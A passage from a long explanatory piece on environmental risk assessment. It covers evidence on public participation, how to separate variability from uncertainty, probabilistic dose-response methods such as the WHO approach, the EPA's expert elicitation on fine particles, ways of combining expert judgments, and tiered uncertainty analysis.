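In 2008 the Academies returned to the question, at the request of the EPA, the Energy Department and the Food and Drug Administration, in the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. Its evidence chapter, *The Effects of Public Participation*, concluded that participation is on average associated with better results, but that a badly run process can do more harm than having less participation. The panel warned that researchers who favor participation may be more likely to study it. The panel was also not entirely independent of the earlier committee, since Paul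 Stern co-edited both reports.

The panel found few true experiments. In one, Arvai (2003) told 378 people about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. Everyone received the same information about risks and benefits. Some heard that experts had planned the mission, while others heard that planning had relied equally on experts and the public. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. This is good evidence that participation increases acceptance, but not that it improves decisions. It also suggests that an agency might gain support merely by claiming to have consulted people.

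Langbein (2005) compared real decisions by surveying 152 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six ordinary ones. Participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But the negotiated rules led to just as many lawsuits. The ratings may partly reflect a *halo effect*, in which people who like one aspect of a process rate the rest of it more highly.

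Research on estuaries found a similar gap between opinion and behavior. Participants in 20 estuaries with a federal program of joint planning reported more trust and more effective policies than those in 10 estuaries outside it. But the estuaries in the program did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The National Academies panel noted that the program may have attracted the estuaries with the hardest problems.

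Beierle and Cayford rated the same 239 cases on five goals: better decisions, attention to public values, less conflict, more trust and a better-informed public. Cases that did well on one goal tended to do well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46. This counts against the idea that trying to please everyone inevitably leads to worse decisions, as critics often fear, but the same researchers scored all five goals from the same accounts, which could inflate the correlation. Whether participation leads to a cleaner environment is still in dispute.

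### Delay, capture and lay judgment

The National Research Council committee acknowledged that a company that profits from the status quo can delay a decision by asking for more studies or meetings, and that broader analysis may cost more at first. It replied that leaving people out also causes delays, because people whose concerns an agency never studied may go to court and attack the studies it did carry out. For major decisions, the committee expected early discussion to save time and money overall, but it offered no figures. Langbein found that negotiated rules led to just as many lawsuits, which is evidence against that expectation. The committee's answer on cost is more convincing for routine permits, where its approach might require little or no extra work.

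Organizers can limit delay if participants agree beforehand on how to end the deliberation, such as by a deadline or a vote. The National Academies chapter also described a "half veto", under which it takes two participants to block a decision.

Capture by organized interests is a harder problem, because trade groups have lawyers and specialists while residents near a factory may have neither. The committee wanted agencies to pay for technical help from advisers the weaker groups trust, but admitted there was little experience with this. The formats that look best to participants may also be the easiest to capture. According to the National Academies, over 90 percent of the negotiations and mediations in the 239 cases were rated highly successful, compared with less than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings. But some of the intensive processes reached agreement by leaving out participants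 or avoiding difficult issues.

Agencies can also misuse participation by inviting comments they don't intend to use. The 2008 panel called on agencies to make a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists article *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. The 1996 committee mentioned a stronger safeguard, declaring in advance that the result of a deliberation would bind the agency, but it hadn't studied the advantages and disadvantages.

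Finally, critics doubt that ordinary people can judge technical questions. But Beierle found that participants had little technical or issue-related expertise in only about 15 percent of the cases with usable data. That is reassuring about the decisions, though it also means that many of these processes did not test the judgment of ordinary citizens.

Ortwin Renn and colleagues developed a procedure in Western Europe that gives specialists and citizens different jobs. Interest groups first list the options and the consequences they care about. Specialists then estimate those consequences for each option and record their disagreements on video. Panels of citizens, some chosen at random, watch the videos or question the specialists directly, and recommend a decision. The panels can ask for more analysis, and the procedure doesn't require a single agreed account of the science. Organizers had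 used it with some success in choosing sites for waste facilities, but the 1996 committee thought there was too little experience with it to recommend it confidently.

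## Keeping differences between people apart from lack of knowledge

People who take part in a risk decision may care as much about who bears the risk as about its average size, as critics of California's ranking project did. An average doesn't show who bears the risk, and neither does a range unless the assessors explain what it covers. If estimates of a cancer risk span a factor of 100, the assessors may not know how potent the chemical is (uncertainty), or they may know that some people are 100 times as sensitive as others (variability). *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, tells the EPA to keep the two "conceptually separate" whenever it describes a risk.

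Differences between people (variability) should be kept apart from lack of knowledge (uncertainty) because they call for different responses. More research may reduce uncertainty, for instance about whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats also does so in humans. Until it does, officials may choose to be cautious. Research can't remove variability, but officials can protect the people at greatest risk. If children are more sensitive to a chemical than adults, they may need a stricter limit. People who live close to busy roads breathe in more exhaust than average, so a city can build its schools away from those roads. People can also protect themselves, for instance by eating less swordfish, which is high in methylmercury.

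### One figure, three different towns

Suppose assessors in the invented town of 50,000 have narrowed the potency of the solvent in the town's well to two values, which they consider equally likely. For most residents, the lifetime cancer risk is 1 in a million at the low value and 1 in 10,000 at the high one. A tenth of residents are ten times as sensitive, so their risk is 1 in 100,000 at the low value and 1 in 1,000 at the high one.

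An assessor who pools these figures multiplies the 50 percent chance of high potency by the 10 percent of residents who are sensitive, and reports a 5 percent chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the result hides the fact that either 5,000 people have a 1 in 1,000 risk or nobody does.

The same 5 percent would describe a town of 50,000 where 2,500 residents certainly face that risk, and another where there is a 5 percent chance that all 50,000 do. In the first town, officials should find and protect the 2,500, and further study of the solvent's potency would waste money. In the second, either everyone faces the risk or no one does, so there is no special group to protect, and a study of potency could be very useful.

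The original town has reason to do both. At the high potency, it can expect 9.5 cancers, 5 of them among the 5,000 sensitive residents, so giving bottled water to that group alone would prevent more than half of the cases. At the low potency, the bottled water would prevent only 0.05 of a case.

Assessors often mix uncertainty with variability. The EPA grades its data on factory emissions from A to E, and gives an A when the data come from many randomly selected facilities. The National Academies committee objected that this grade combines the two. The grade doesn't account for measurement errors, and the rest of the assessment then leaves out the differences between facilities.

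### Two-stage simulation

Real assessments involve too many quantities to calculate by hand, so assessors use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for each quantity and tallies the results. To separate uncertainty from variability, they run one loop of draws inside another.

The outer loop draws a value for each unknown quantity, such as the solvent's potency. The computer holds those values fixed while the inner loop draws, say, 10,000 residents, each with their own sensitivity and water consumption, and calculates the risk to each. The computer then records a result, such as the share of residents whose risk is at least 1 in 1,000. The outer loop then draws new values, and the process repeats.

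Of 1,000 outer draws for the invented town, about 500 would put a tenth of residents at that level of risk, and about 500 would put nobody there. A simulation with a single loop would draw a new potency for every resident and put 5 percent of them at that level of risk. The real share could not be 5 percent, because the solvent has the same potency for everyone who drinks it, apart from differences in their sensitivity.

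The two-stage results let assessors make a more informative statement about risk. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, specialists in low-dose risk wanted to be able to say, with a stated degree of confidence, that the risk to a person at a given percentile of the population does not exceed some level. In the invented town, assessors can say with 50 percent confidence that the risk to someone more sensitive than 95 percent of residents does not exceed 1 in 100,000. This statement separates differences between residents (the percentile) from the assessors' lack of knowledge (the confidence level).

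### How much people differ

The ten-to-one ratio in the example is realistic. The National Academies committee collected estimates of how much more sensitive some people are than others:

| More sensitive group | Harm | Ratio of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, compared with nonsmokers | Lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes | 10 to 20 |
| Smokers, compared with nonsmokers | Lung cancer from arsenic | 20 |
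| People with hepatitis, compared with people without it | Liver cancer from aflatoxin, a mold poison in food | 10 to 30 |
| People with some inherited cancer disorders, compared with the general population | Cancer from radiation | About 10 |
| The person at the 95th percentile, compared with the median person | Cancer in general, from a model | 50 |

The committee warned readers to interpret the ratios carefully because the sensitive groups differ greatly in size. Some groups are also easier for officials to identify than others. A campaign to test homes for radon can target smokers, who know that they smoke, but many people with an inherited susceptibility don't know they have it.

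Traits can also matter more together than separately. In one study, the risk of melanoma was much higher in people who had poor DNA repair and also either tanned poorly or had unusual moles, though poor DNA repair alone did not raise the risk. An assessor who examined one trait at a time could have missed this higher-risk group.

### What the factor of 10 hides

For harms other than cancer, the EPA in 2009 still allowed for differences between people by dividing the dose by 10, much as Fitzhugh and Lehman had in the 1950s. Its main database of chemical assessments contained a few smaller factors but none larger, although several ratios in the table exceed 10.

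The National Academies committee thought the factor was opaque as well as inflexible. The EPA calls it an "uncertainty factor", but it largely covers real differences between people. The name can suggest that the dose before division is the true danger level and that the factor only adds extra caution. Assessors also multiply it by other factors, which account for differences between animals and humans and for missing studies. The final limit doesn't show how much of the margin serves each purpose.

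That limit, the *reference dose*, is supposed to carry no appreciable risk, but nobody can tell from it how many people a higher dose would harm, or whether a lower one would harm anyone. So an agency that cuts exposure from twice the reference dose to just below it can't estimate how many illnesses it has prevented. Rodricks and Levy added that the public can't see how much risk officials have decided to accept.

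The committee cited a rough estimate by Hattis and colleagues (2002) that, for a typical chemical, the person at the 98th percentile is about nine times as sensitive as the median person. If that is right, and if sensitivity follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, as they assumed, dividing the median person's dose by 10 leaves out nearly 2 percent of people, or about 18,000 in a city of a million. The share would be larger for chemicals to which people's sensitivity varies more.

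For most carcinogens, the EPA in effect used a factor of 1. It argued that its straight-line default overstates risk by enough to cover sensitive people, but the committee found no evidence for this. If the true relationship is a straight line, the statistical margin in the calculation is typically no more than a factor of 2, far less than the differences in the table.

### One approach to cancer and other harms

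The National Academies committee proposed a single approach to cancer and other harms. The EPA usually assumed that harms other than cancer have a threshold, an exposure below which they do not occur. The committee argued that a population may have no threshold even if every person in it does. Suppose 100,000 people have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 units above their present exposure. Each extra unit then pushes another 1,000 people over their threshold, so the number of people harmed rises in a straight line from the first unit.

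This is most likely when a disease is common or when people already take in similar substances, because some people will already be close to their thresholds. For example, carbon monoxide ties up about 0.5 percent of the hemoglobin in an average person's blood, and levels of 2 to 6 percent worsen chest pain in people with heart disease. Xenon acts as an anesthetic when it makes up about 70 percent of the air a person breathes, but ordinary air contains only 0.0000087 percent. The committee thought a straight-line relationship between dose and risk was worth considering for carbon monoxide, and a threshold was reasonable for xenon.

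Under the proposal, assessors would first study how a chemical causes harm, what similar exposures people already have and who is vulnerable. They would then decide whether risk at low doses rises in a straight line for individuals, for the population only, or for neither. They would assume a straight line for the population unless evidence ruled it out. Probability distributions would replace the fixed factors, and the reference dose would become the dose that harms a stated share of people, such as 1 in 100,000, with a stated confidence. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* called this a significant departure from EPA practice.

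The committee tried the method on phosgene, an industrial gas that damages the airways. After adjusting for species and the length of the study, it estimated that 85 micrograms per cubic meter of air would affect 10 percent of people. If risk falls in proportion to concentration below that level, 0.0085 micrograms would affect 1 in 100,000. The EPA's official limit was 0.3 micrograms, which would affect about 1 in 3,000 under the same assumption. But if phosgene has a threshold for the whole population, exposure at the official limit may harm nobody.

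For cancer, the committee suggested assuming that the person at the 95th percentile is 25 times as sensitive as the median person. This would raise both the estimated number of cases and the estimated risk to sensitive people. With the same kind of skewed distribution as before, the average risk is 6.8 times the median risk, because a few very sensitive people pull the average up. If the median risk is 1 in a million, the expected number of cancers in a population of a million is 6.8 instead of one. An agency therefore needs to know how people differ even if it cares only about the total number of cases.

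Rodricks and Levy report that critics questioned how often risks are linear at low doses and raised technical objections to the calculations. The committee acknowledged that its approach would take more analysis and training, and that data on human differences often come from small groups of patients in drug studies, who may not represent everyone else. *Public health and chronic low chlordecone exposure in Guadeloupe, Part 1*, on an insecticide that contaminates the island, was one of the first studies designed to follow the recommendations.

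### The WHO method

A later method avoids part of this dispute. Chiu and Slob developed it alongside a project of the World Health Organization's (WHO) chemical safety program. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015), they argued that assessors can start using probabilities before anyone settles which default to use at low doses.

Officials begin by choosing how large an effect they want to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it, and how confident they want to be. Assessors then estimate the dose that causes the effect in animals, convert it to a dose for the median person, and finally to a dose for a sensitive person. At each step they carry the uncertainty forward. Chiu and Slob illustrated this with data on rats whose body weight changed when they received a chemical:

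| Dose that changes body weight by 5 percent | 90 percent range (milligrams per kilogram a day) | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| In rats | 5.6 to 11 | 2 |
| In the median person | 0.53 to 5.5 | 10 |
| In a person more sensitive than 99 percent of people | 0.031 to 1.4 | 45 |

If an agency set its limit at 0.031 milligrams, it could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of people would have a weight change of 5 percent or more. Dividing the low end of the rat estimate by the traditional factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.056 milligrams, which is nearly twice as high, and doesn't let the agency state a confidence level or the share of people affected. In a second example, on stomach tumors in mice, the final ranges were about as wide, at 43-fold to 61-fold depending on how the two researchers interpreted the tumors.

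The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how much people differ in their response to a particular chemical. The method's standard distribution draws on 37 datasets on how human bodies process substances and 26 on how they react to them. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, an assessment of HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make fluorinated plastics, replaced the old factor of 10 for human differences with a range from about 2 to 42. The resulting limit was 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram a day, half the 0.001 that the conventional method gave. The two limits are similar in this case, but the conventional method didn't show how uncertain its limit was.

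### Where the distinction blurs

Differences between chemicals become uncertainty when an assessor has only one chemical to consider. The National Academies committee cited a comparison of short and long animal studies of 61 chemicals. On average, the highest dose without observed harm was about twice as high in the short studies, but for some chemicals the gap was much larger. If an assessor has only a short study of a new chemical, the spread among the 61 indicates how uncertain the assessor should be about the result of a long study.

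The amount of variability between people can itself be uncertain. The WHO method therefore draws a value for that amount in its outer loop before doing the calculations for a sensitive person.

The distinction also depends on who is asking. To an official in the invented town, the sensitive tenth is a group to protect. A resident who doesn't know whether she belongs to that group is uncertain about both her own sensitivity and the solvent's potency. The pooled figure is right for her, because she does have a 5 percent chance of facing a 1 in 1,000 risk. She could take a test to find out whether she is sensitive, but that wouldn't change how many residents are.

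Finally, it may be impossible to tell whether individuals differed in sensitivity or only in luck. If 10 of 100 mice develop tumors, those 10 may have been more sensitive than the rest, or all 100 may have had a 10 percent chance. Chiu and Slob analyzed their tumor data both ways and found that the choice mattered less than the other uncertainties, though it mattered more at lower risks. For a tumor rate of 1 percent in people, the low ends of the two dose ranges differed by a factor of about 2. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is closer to the risks that regulators usually worry about, they differed by a factor of 7.

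## Uncertain models and the use of expert judgment

Chiu and Slob analyzed their tumor data in two ways because they couldn't tell which account of the tumors was right. This is model uncertainty, which is usually harder to reduce than parameter uncertainty. Testing more mice can give a more precise estimate of the slope of a dose-response line without showing whether the line stays straight at low doses.

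The EPA had this problem when it set its 2001 limit for arsenic in drinking water. According to the Institute of Medicine, the agency compared ten dose-response models fitted to cancer data from Taiwan. It chose one in which risk does not rise unusually steeply at low doses, because it knew of no biological reason for such a rise. An Academy panel then reviewed the models and the other uncertainties and concluded that the risks were greater than the EPA had estimated, but the agency kept its limit of 10 micrograms per liter.

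### Doubt about whether the cause exists

Sometimes assessors don't know whether a substance causes the harm at all. The sweetener saccharin seemed to pose a cancer risk to people because it gave rats bladder tumors. The National Research Council committee noted that 20 years of further research had suggested that the conditions that caused those tumors may not occur in humans. If so, a better estimate of saccharin's potency in rats would not have helped regulators.

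Trichloroethylene's links to cancer in workers may not be causal, and if they are, estimates of its potency still differ by a factor of 100. The 2009 National Academies committee described two ways to present these two uncertainties together.

One is a single probability distribution with a lump of probability at zero. Suppose specialists think there is a 40 percent chance that the solvent in the invented town's well causes no cancer in people. If it does cause cancer, they consider the low and high potencies equally likely. Leaving aside differences in sensitivity, the town of 50,000 has a 40 percent chance of no extra cancers, a 30 percent chance of 0.05 expected extra cancers, and a 30 percent chance of 5. The average is about 1.5, which is not close to any of the three values.

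The average is still useful for choosing between options. The $2 million filter removes 90 percent of the solvent, so it would prevent about 1.4 cancers on average. At $10 million per cancer prevented, that benefit is worth nearly $14 million. The filter would be worth its cost unless the chance that the solvent causes cancer fell below about 9 percent, so the choice doesn't depend on whether specialists put that chance at 30 or 90 percent.

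The other way is to write separate *causal scenarios*. In one, the solvent causes no cancer. In another, risk rises in a straight line with dose, and in a third it follows a curve. Assessors assume each scenario in turn is true and work out the likely range of results. The National Academies committee thought these analyses were much simpler and more people might understand them. Specialists also don't have to assign probabilities to rival curves, which is often difficult. But an official who sees only the results may give a scenario that hardly any toxicologist believes as much weight as one that most accept. That may be unavoidable when specialists can't agree on any probabilities, but here they could at least say which scenarios they find more likely.

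The committee also warned against measuring small uncertainties when the uncertainty about causes is much larger. Assessors can easily find out how much water people drink, but it is much harder to learn whether children are unusually sensitive to a chemical or which diseases it causes. If a survey in the invented town narrowed the estimate of average water consumption from between 1 and 2 liters a day to almost exactly 1.5, the expected number of cancers would still be between zero and about five.

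The EPA did a formal probability analysis for its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule, on pollution that drifts across state lines. According to the National Academies, the analysis covered only sampling error in studies of health effects and of the dollar value of avoiding them. It treated the models of emissions and of how pollution travels as exact, so its 95 percent intervals did not warrant 95 percent confidence. The Institute of Medicine reported that the EPA listed the likelihood that particles in the air cause premature death among the uncertainties it had not captured.

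### How an elicitation works

When studies can't settle such a question, an agency can ask specialists for their probabilities through *expert elicitation*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert judgment in 1975 to estimate the chance of reactor accidents. The EPA was slower to adopt the method, but it had a strong reason to try it on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across. In its cost-benefit analyses of the Clean Air Act, prevented deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the dollar benefits. The benefit estimates therefore depended largely on how much the death rate falls when particle levels fall.

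In 2002 an Academy committee advised the EPA to use expert elicitation where data were limited or conflicting. The agency hired a consulting firm, Industrial Economics, which ran a pilot with five experts and then a full study with 12. The EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes the full study.

The firm began by defining the question. Analysts often check a question by asking whether someone who knew everything could answer it without requesting more information. The firm settled on asking by what percentage annual deaths among US adults would change if the average level of fine particles fell permanently by 1 microgram per cubic meter. In the pilot, it had asked separately about short-term and long-term exposure, and the experts had struggled to finish in an eight-hour day. This time it asked for the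 combined effect. It spent 16 months on the interview script, which more than 30 scientists discussed at a symposium and two EPA scientists tested in full-length rehearsals.

Next, the firm chose the experts. For the pilot it had drawn them from two Academy committees, and the EPA's science advisers had worried about how few there were. For the full study it asked researchers to nominate their peers, which reduced its own influence over the panel. It first planned on nine experts, partly because a federal paperwork law requires special clearance to question more than nine people. It later raised the number to 12. The panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician.

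The experts received a briefing book and a disc with more than 100 studies. In January 2006 they met to discuss the evidence and learn about the errors people make when they judge probabilities. The 1996 and 2009 committees had both listed the main ones:

| Tendency | Effect on an expert's judgment |
|---|---|
| Availability | Events that the expert often hears about seem more likely |
| Anchoring | The estimate stays too close to the first number the expert saw |
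| Representativeness | The expert relies on a similar-looking event, even if the similarity is irrelevant |
| Disqualification | The expert ignores or discounts evidence against a strong belief |
| Belief in the "law of small numbers" | The expert trusts small samples too much |
| Overconfidence | The expert overestimates the chance of being right |

Anchoring can strongly affect people's estimates. The National Research Council committee described an experiment in which two groups estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. Researchers told one group that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year and the other that car accidents kill 50,000. The second group gave higher figures for every other cause. A well-known study can anchor a specialist's estimates in the same way, and reviewers of the EPA's pilot had asked the firm to guard against such anchoring.

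Each interview in the full study lasted about eight hours. Before asking for any numbers, interviewers asked how particles might kill, which studies were most convincing and what could have biased those studies. Each expert then wrote the important factors on cards and ranked them, to avoid forgetting any later. Next, the expert chose the shape of the curve relating particle levels to deaths, and gave a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles for its slope. Software plotted the answers and converted them into numbers of deaths, and the expert adjusted the answers until they matched the views expressed earlier in the interview.

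In June the firm showed the panel everyone's answers without names. It did not seek agreement, but experts could revise their answers privately if they explained why. Four experts made changes, but only one altered any percentiles.

### Twelve answers on fine particles

Ten of the 12 experts put the chance that fine particles cause premature death at 90 percent or higher. The other two said 70 and 35 percent. Seven experts kept their doubt about causation separate from their estimates of the effect, and five included it. The median estimates in both groups ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent fewer deaths for each microgram reduction in fine particles.

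The most doubtful expert, whom the firm called K, gave a 35 percent chance of a causal link, and thus a 65 percent chance that cleaner air would prevent no deaths. That 65 percent is a real example of a lump at zero, and it makes the median of K's estimate zero, though not the average. K was also the only expert to include a threshold, and gave even odds that one existed. If one did, K thought it was below 10 micrograms and probably below 5.

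In almost all cases, the experts' ranges were wider than the statistical margins in the most influential studies. The EPA report took this as a sign that the process captured more of the uncertainty. This is some evidence against overconfidence, but nobody can check whether the ranges were wide enough. The 1996 committee noted that people judge probabilities best when they get frequent feedback, as they might with highway deaths; experts get no such feedback on the true effect of a microgram of particles.

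The 12 answers were also less independent than they look. All the experts relied on the same core studies, mainly two that had followed large groups of Americans for years. The panel included Douglas Dockery, Arden Pope and Daniel Krewski, who had led major papers on those groups. They knew the evidence as well as anyone, but an undetected flaw in the studies could have misled most of the panel in the same direction.

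### Separate benefit estimates for each expert

In its cost-benefit analysis of the national standard for fine particles, the EPA calculated a separate estimate from each expert's judgment and did not weight or combine the estimates. One reviewer of the pilot had thought it was wrong to merge the experts' distributions, and some had warned that an average might be a figure none of the experts accepted.

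The National Academies committee doubted that an official could do much with separate estimates, since they don't show how likely each one is. But an official can use them to check whether the choice of expert matters. Suppose a rule would cut particle levels by 1 microgram in a region where 50,000 adults die each year. The experts' medians imply between 350 and 800 fewer deaths a year. An expert who gave the lowest figure, but only a 35 percent chance of a causal link, would expect about 120. At $10 million per death, the benefits range from about $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. A rule that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile on every estimate, so officials don't need to combine them. If the rule costs $2 billion a year, it costs more than the benefits the most doubtful expert would expect, and officials have to decide how much weight to give that expert.

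The agency later used the experts' judgments in its analysis of a stricter ozone standard, because controls on the gases that form ozone also reduce fine particles. The EPA estimated that lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million would bring $3.6 billion to $16 billion in benefits in 2020. Part of that range comes from disagreement about ozone itself. If the controls cost $2 billion a year, the benefits would exceed the costs throughout the range, but at $8 billion, whether they did would depend on whose estimate was right.

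However, the law bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards, so the agency could not have rejected either standard because an expert's estimate put the benefits below the costs. The disagreement could matter more for rules where the agency can weigh costs, or for states choosing how to meet a standard.

The agency was also wary of showing these numbers to officials. Congress's audit office reported that the EPA had used expert elicitation in a draft analysis of the particle standard to estimate ranges for the number of deaths the standard would prevent (GAO 2006). The agency considered the estimates in that draft so uncertain that it left them out of the executive summary.

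### Ways of combining experts

The simplest way to combine experts' judgments is to average their probabilities with equal weights. Some reviewers of the EPA pilot said they would be most comfortable with equal weights if the agency had to combine the answers at all. The method is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to rank eminent scientists, but it gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one.

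An alternative is to weight experts by how well they do on a test. The best-known version comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Analysts ask each expert questions in the same field whose answers the expert doesn't know but the analysts do, or soon will. For air pollution, they might ask for next month's average particle level in 20 cities. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90 percent sure of each, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because anyone can be right by giving a uselessly wide range.

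Cooke's method weights experts by demonstrated skill instead of reputation. Its weakness is that someone who predicts particle levels well may not judge well whether particles kill. The National Academies committee noted that specialists still disagreed about the merits of such weights. It also saw a problem with testing and training experts when nobody can observe what they are estimating, such as the risk of a disease at the low doses found in the environment.

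Experts may also disagree about the model itself. If one is sure that particles have no effect and another is sure that each microgram raises deaths by 1 percent, the average is 0.5 percent, which both consider wrong. That average is useless as a forecast, but it is a reasonable guide to how much to spend on prevention if each expert is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that the average of 1.5 cancers was useful in the invented town. Officials should still see both opinions, since the average hides the disagreement.

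*Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations* (Krutilla, Good and Graham, 2015) later combined the fine-particle judgments to produce probability distributions for the cost-effectiveness of nine EPA rules. The EPA's consultants had already pooled the answers in a simplified test and found that no single expert's answers affected the overall result by more than 8 percent. The averaging method matters little when estimates are so close together. The ordinary average of 0.7 and 1.6 percent is 1.15 percent, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.06 percent.

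### Freudenburg's calculation

The choice matters far more when estimates differ by factors of thousands. The National Research Council committee reproduced a calculation by Freudenburg (1988) about an event whose probability is usually 1 in a million. There is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is only 1 in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

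0.1 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.8 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001008,

or slightly more than 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the most likely figure, and more than 99 percent of it comes from the last term. Replacing 1 in a billion with zero would make almost no difference.

A geometric mean gives a very different answer because it averages the exponents, which are −9, −6 and −3. With the same weights, the high and low estimates cancel out, and the average exponent is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.8 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−3) = −6, which corresponds to 1 in a million.

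Freudenburg's example concerns doubt about a single estimate, but it applies equally well to ten experts, of whom one says 1 in a billion, eight say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 1,000:

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 1 in a million |
| Ordinary average, if the most worried expert fails the test and gets no weight | About 1 in 1.1 million |
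| Ordinary average, if the most worried expert does best and gets half the weight | About 1 in 2,000 |
| No combination | From 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 |

If the event would kill a million people, the ordinary average implies about 100 expected deaths and the geometric mean implies one. At $10 million per death, a safeguard that removes the risk is worth about $1 billion in the first case and $10 million in the second. Anyone who summarizes a survey of AI experts has to make the same choice.

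The case for the ordinary average is that it follows from the rules of probability. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk can't be below 1 in 10,000. To get a lower number, someone has to argue that the worried expert is less than 10 percent likely to be right. That may well be fair, because being one of ten panelists doesn't give an expert a 10 percent chance of being right. If the chance is only 1 percent, the overall risk falls to roughly 1 in 90,000.

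The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are estimating the same quantity from similar evidence, and each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by a given factor. Their errors then tend to cancel. But the method fails when there is doubt about whether a cause exists. If one expert in ten says that the event is impossible, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other nine say. The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because one very high estimate can dominate it. For a decision about a severe harm, the ordinary average is still the better starting point, provided that someone justifies the weight given to the highest estimate and officials can see how much the result depends on it.

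### When to ask experts at all

The 2009 and 2013 committees seem to disagree about how often agencies should use elicitation. The 2009 committee expected few cases in which it would help officials choose between options. Elicitation takes time and money, experts may have conflicts of interest, and it works only if they have substantial evidence to draw on. The committee wanted the EPA to keep the method available but use it only when a decision required it.

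The Institute of Medicine committee, by contrast, recommended expert elicitation as a standard tool for model and parameter uncertainty. It suggested formal elicitation and an analysis of the resulting probabilities when an agency has data on a health risk, and less formal expert judgment along with safety factors when the agency has little or no data. It also recommended elicitation for judging whether a pollution control will be ready in time, which is often a question for engineers rather than toxicologists.

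Both committees reserved formal elicitation for questions with some evidence behind them, so their positions are closer than they look. The 2009 committee also wrote that formally analyzing whether a substance is hazardous often requires elicitation, so it accepted the method for questions about cause. It thought these questions might well account for most of the overall uncertainty. Neither committee had much evidence that elicitation leads to better decisions.

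Even a well-run elicitation can't cover events that no expert has thought of. The National Research Council committee cited the accidents at the Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry nuclear plants, which resulted from surprising combinations of improbable events. It also quoted a warning by Granger Morgan and colleagues that elicitation could "inadvertently become a substitute for science" in a hurried agency, because asking experts is usually faster and cheaper than doing the research. Morgan was later one of six outside reviewers of the fine-particle study, according to *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006).

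The EPA's two panels show how much new research can change expert opinion. In the 2003–2004 pilot, the five medians ranged from zero to 0.7 percent fewer deaths per microgram, and three experts put the chance of a causal link at only 40 to 50 percent. About two years later, the lowest median on the larger panel was 0.7 percent. The EPA report attributed the change mainly to new studies, although the panels also had different members. In the region with 50,000 adult deaths a year, the pilot's average implied about 165 fewer deaths per microgram, compared with 350 to 800 for the later medians.

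## How much uncertainty analysis a decision needs

The EPA's consultants spent 16 months on the interview script for the fine-particle study. No agency could put that much work into every decision, and much of it would be wasted. In 2009 the National Academies committee thought the EPA had plenty of methods for analyzing uncertainty but no guidance on how much analysis a given assessment needed. As a result, people tended to want either to use the most sophisticated methods every time or to ignore uncertainty and rely on single numbers and defaults. The committee recommended *tiered analysis*, in which assessors start with a simple treatment of uncertainty and refine it only while that could change the decision.

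### Tiers and levels

The committee described two scales of effort. One, from a 2006 draft by the International Programme on Chemical Safety, has four tiers, which the invented town with trichloroethylene in its well can illustrate:

| Tier | Treatment of uncertainty | Example from the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default assumptions that give a single value | Five extra cancers, assuming the highest potency |
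| 1 | A systematic description in words | Nobody knows whether the solvent causes cancer in people, or how potent it is |
| 2 | Bounding values, ranges and sensitivity analysis | Between zero and five extra cancers |
| 3 | Probability distributions | A 40 percent chance of no extra cancers, 30 percent of 0.05 and 30 percent of 5 |

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes the other scale, which has six levels. At level 0, analysts only detect a hazard and identify the ways a system could fail. At level 5, they draw several risk curves to show both how risk varies and how uncertain they are about it.

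The National Academies committee endorsed neither scale because it saw a continuum rather than a few distinct steps. But it urged the EPA to adopt a tiered approach soon, and to decide how much detail to include while planning each assessment. The right amount depends partly on the question. If officials want a safe exposure limit and are not allowed to consider costs, an upper bound on the risk may be enough. If they care only about the most exposed 5 percent of people, they gain little by modeling everyone else.

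Comparisons often need more uncertainty analysis. Suppose assessors are 80 percent sure that a rule's benefits are $20 million, with a 10 percent chance that they are half that and a 10 percent chance that they are double. They are also 80 percent sure that the costs are $15 million, with a 10 percent chance that they are a third of that and a 10 percent chance that they are triple. The committee used these figures to show that the ratio of benefits to costs could be from 0.22 to 8. That is a 36-fold range, although the benefits vary only fourfold and the costs ninefold. There is an 18 percent chance that the costs exceed the benefits.

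### When to stop

The committee advises refining the analysis until one option is clearly best. If a simple comparison of bounds shows this, assessors can stop. If it doesn't, and a wrong choice would do serious harm, they should make the analysis more sophisticated step by step. They also have to count the harm from delay, because while the work continues, people may be breathing or drinking a pollutant, or firms may be paying for unnecessary controls.

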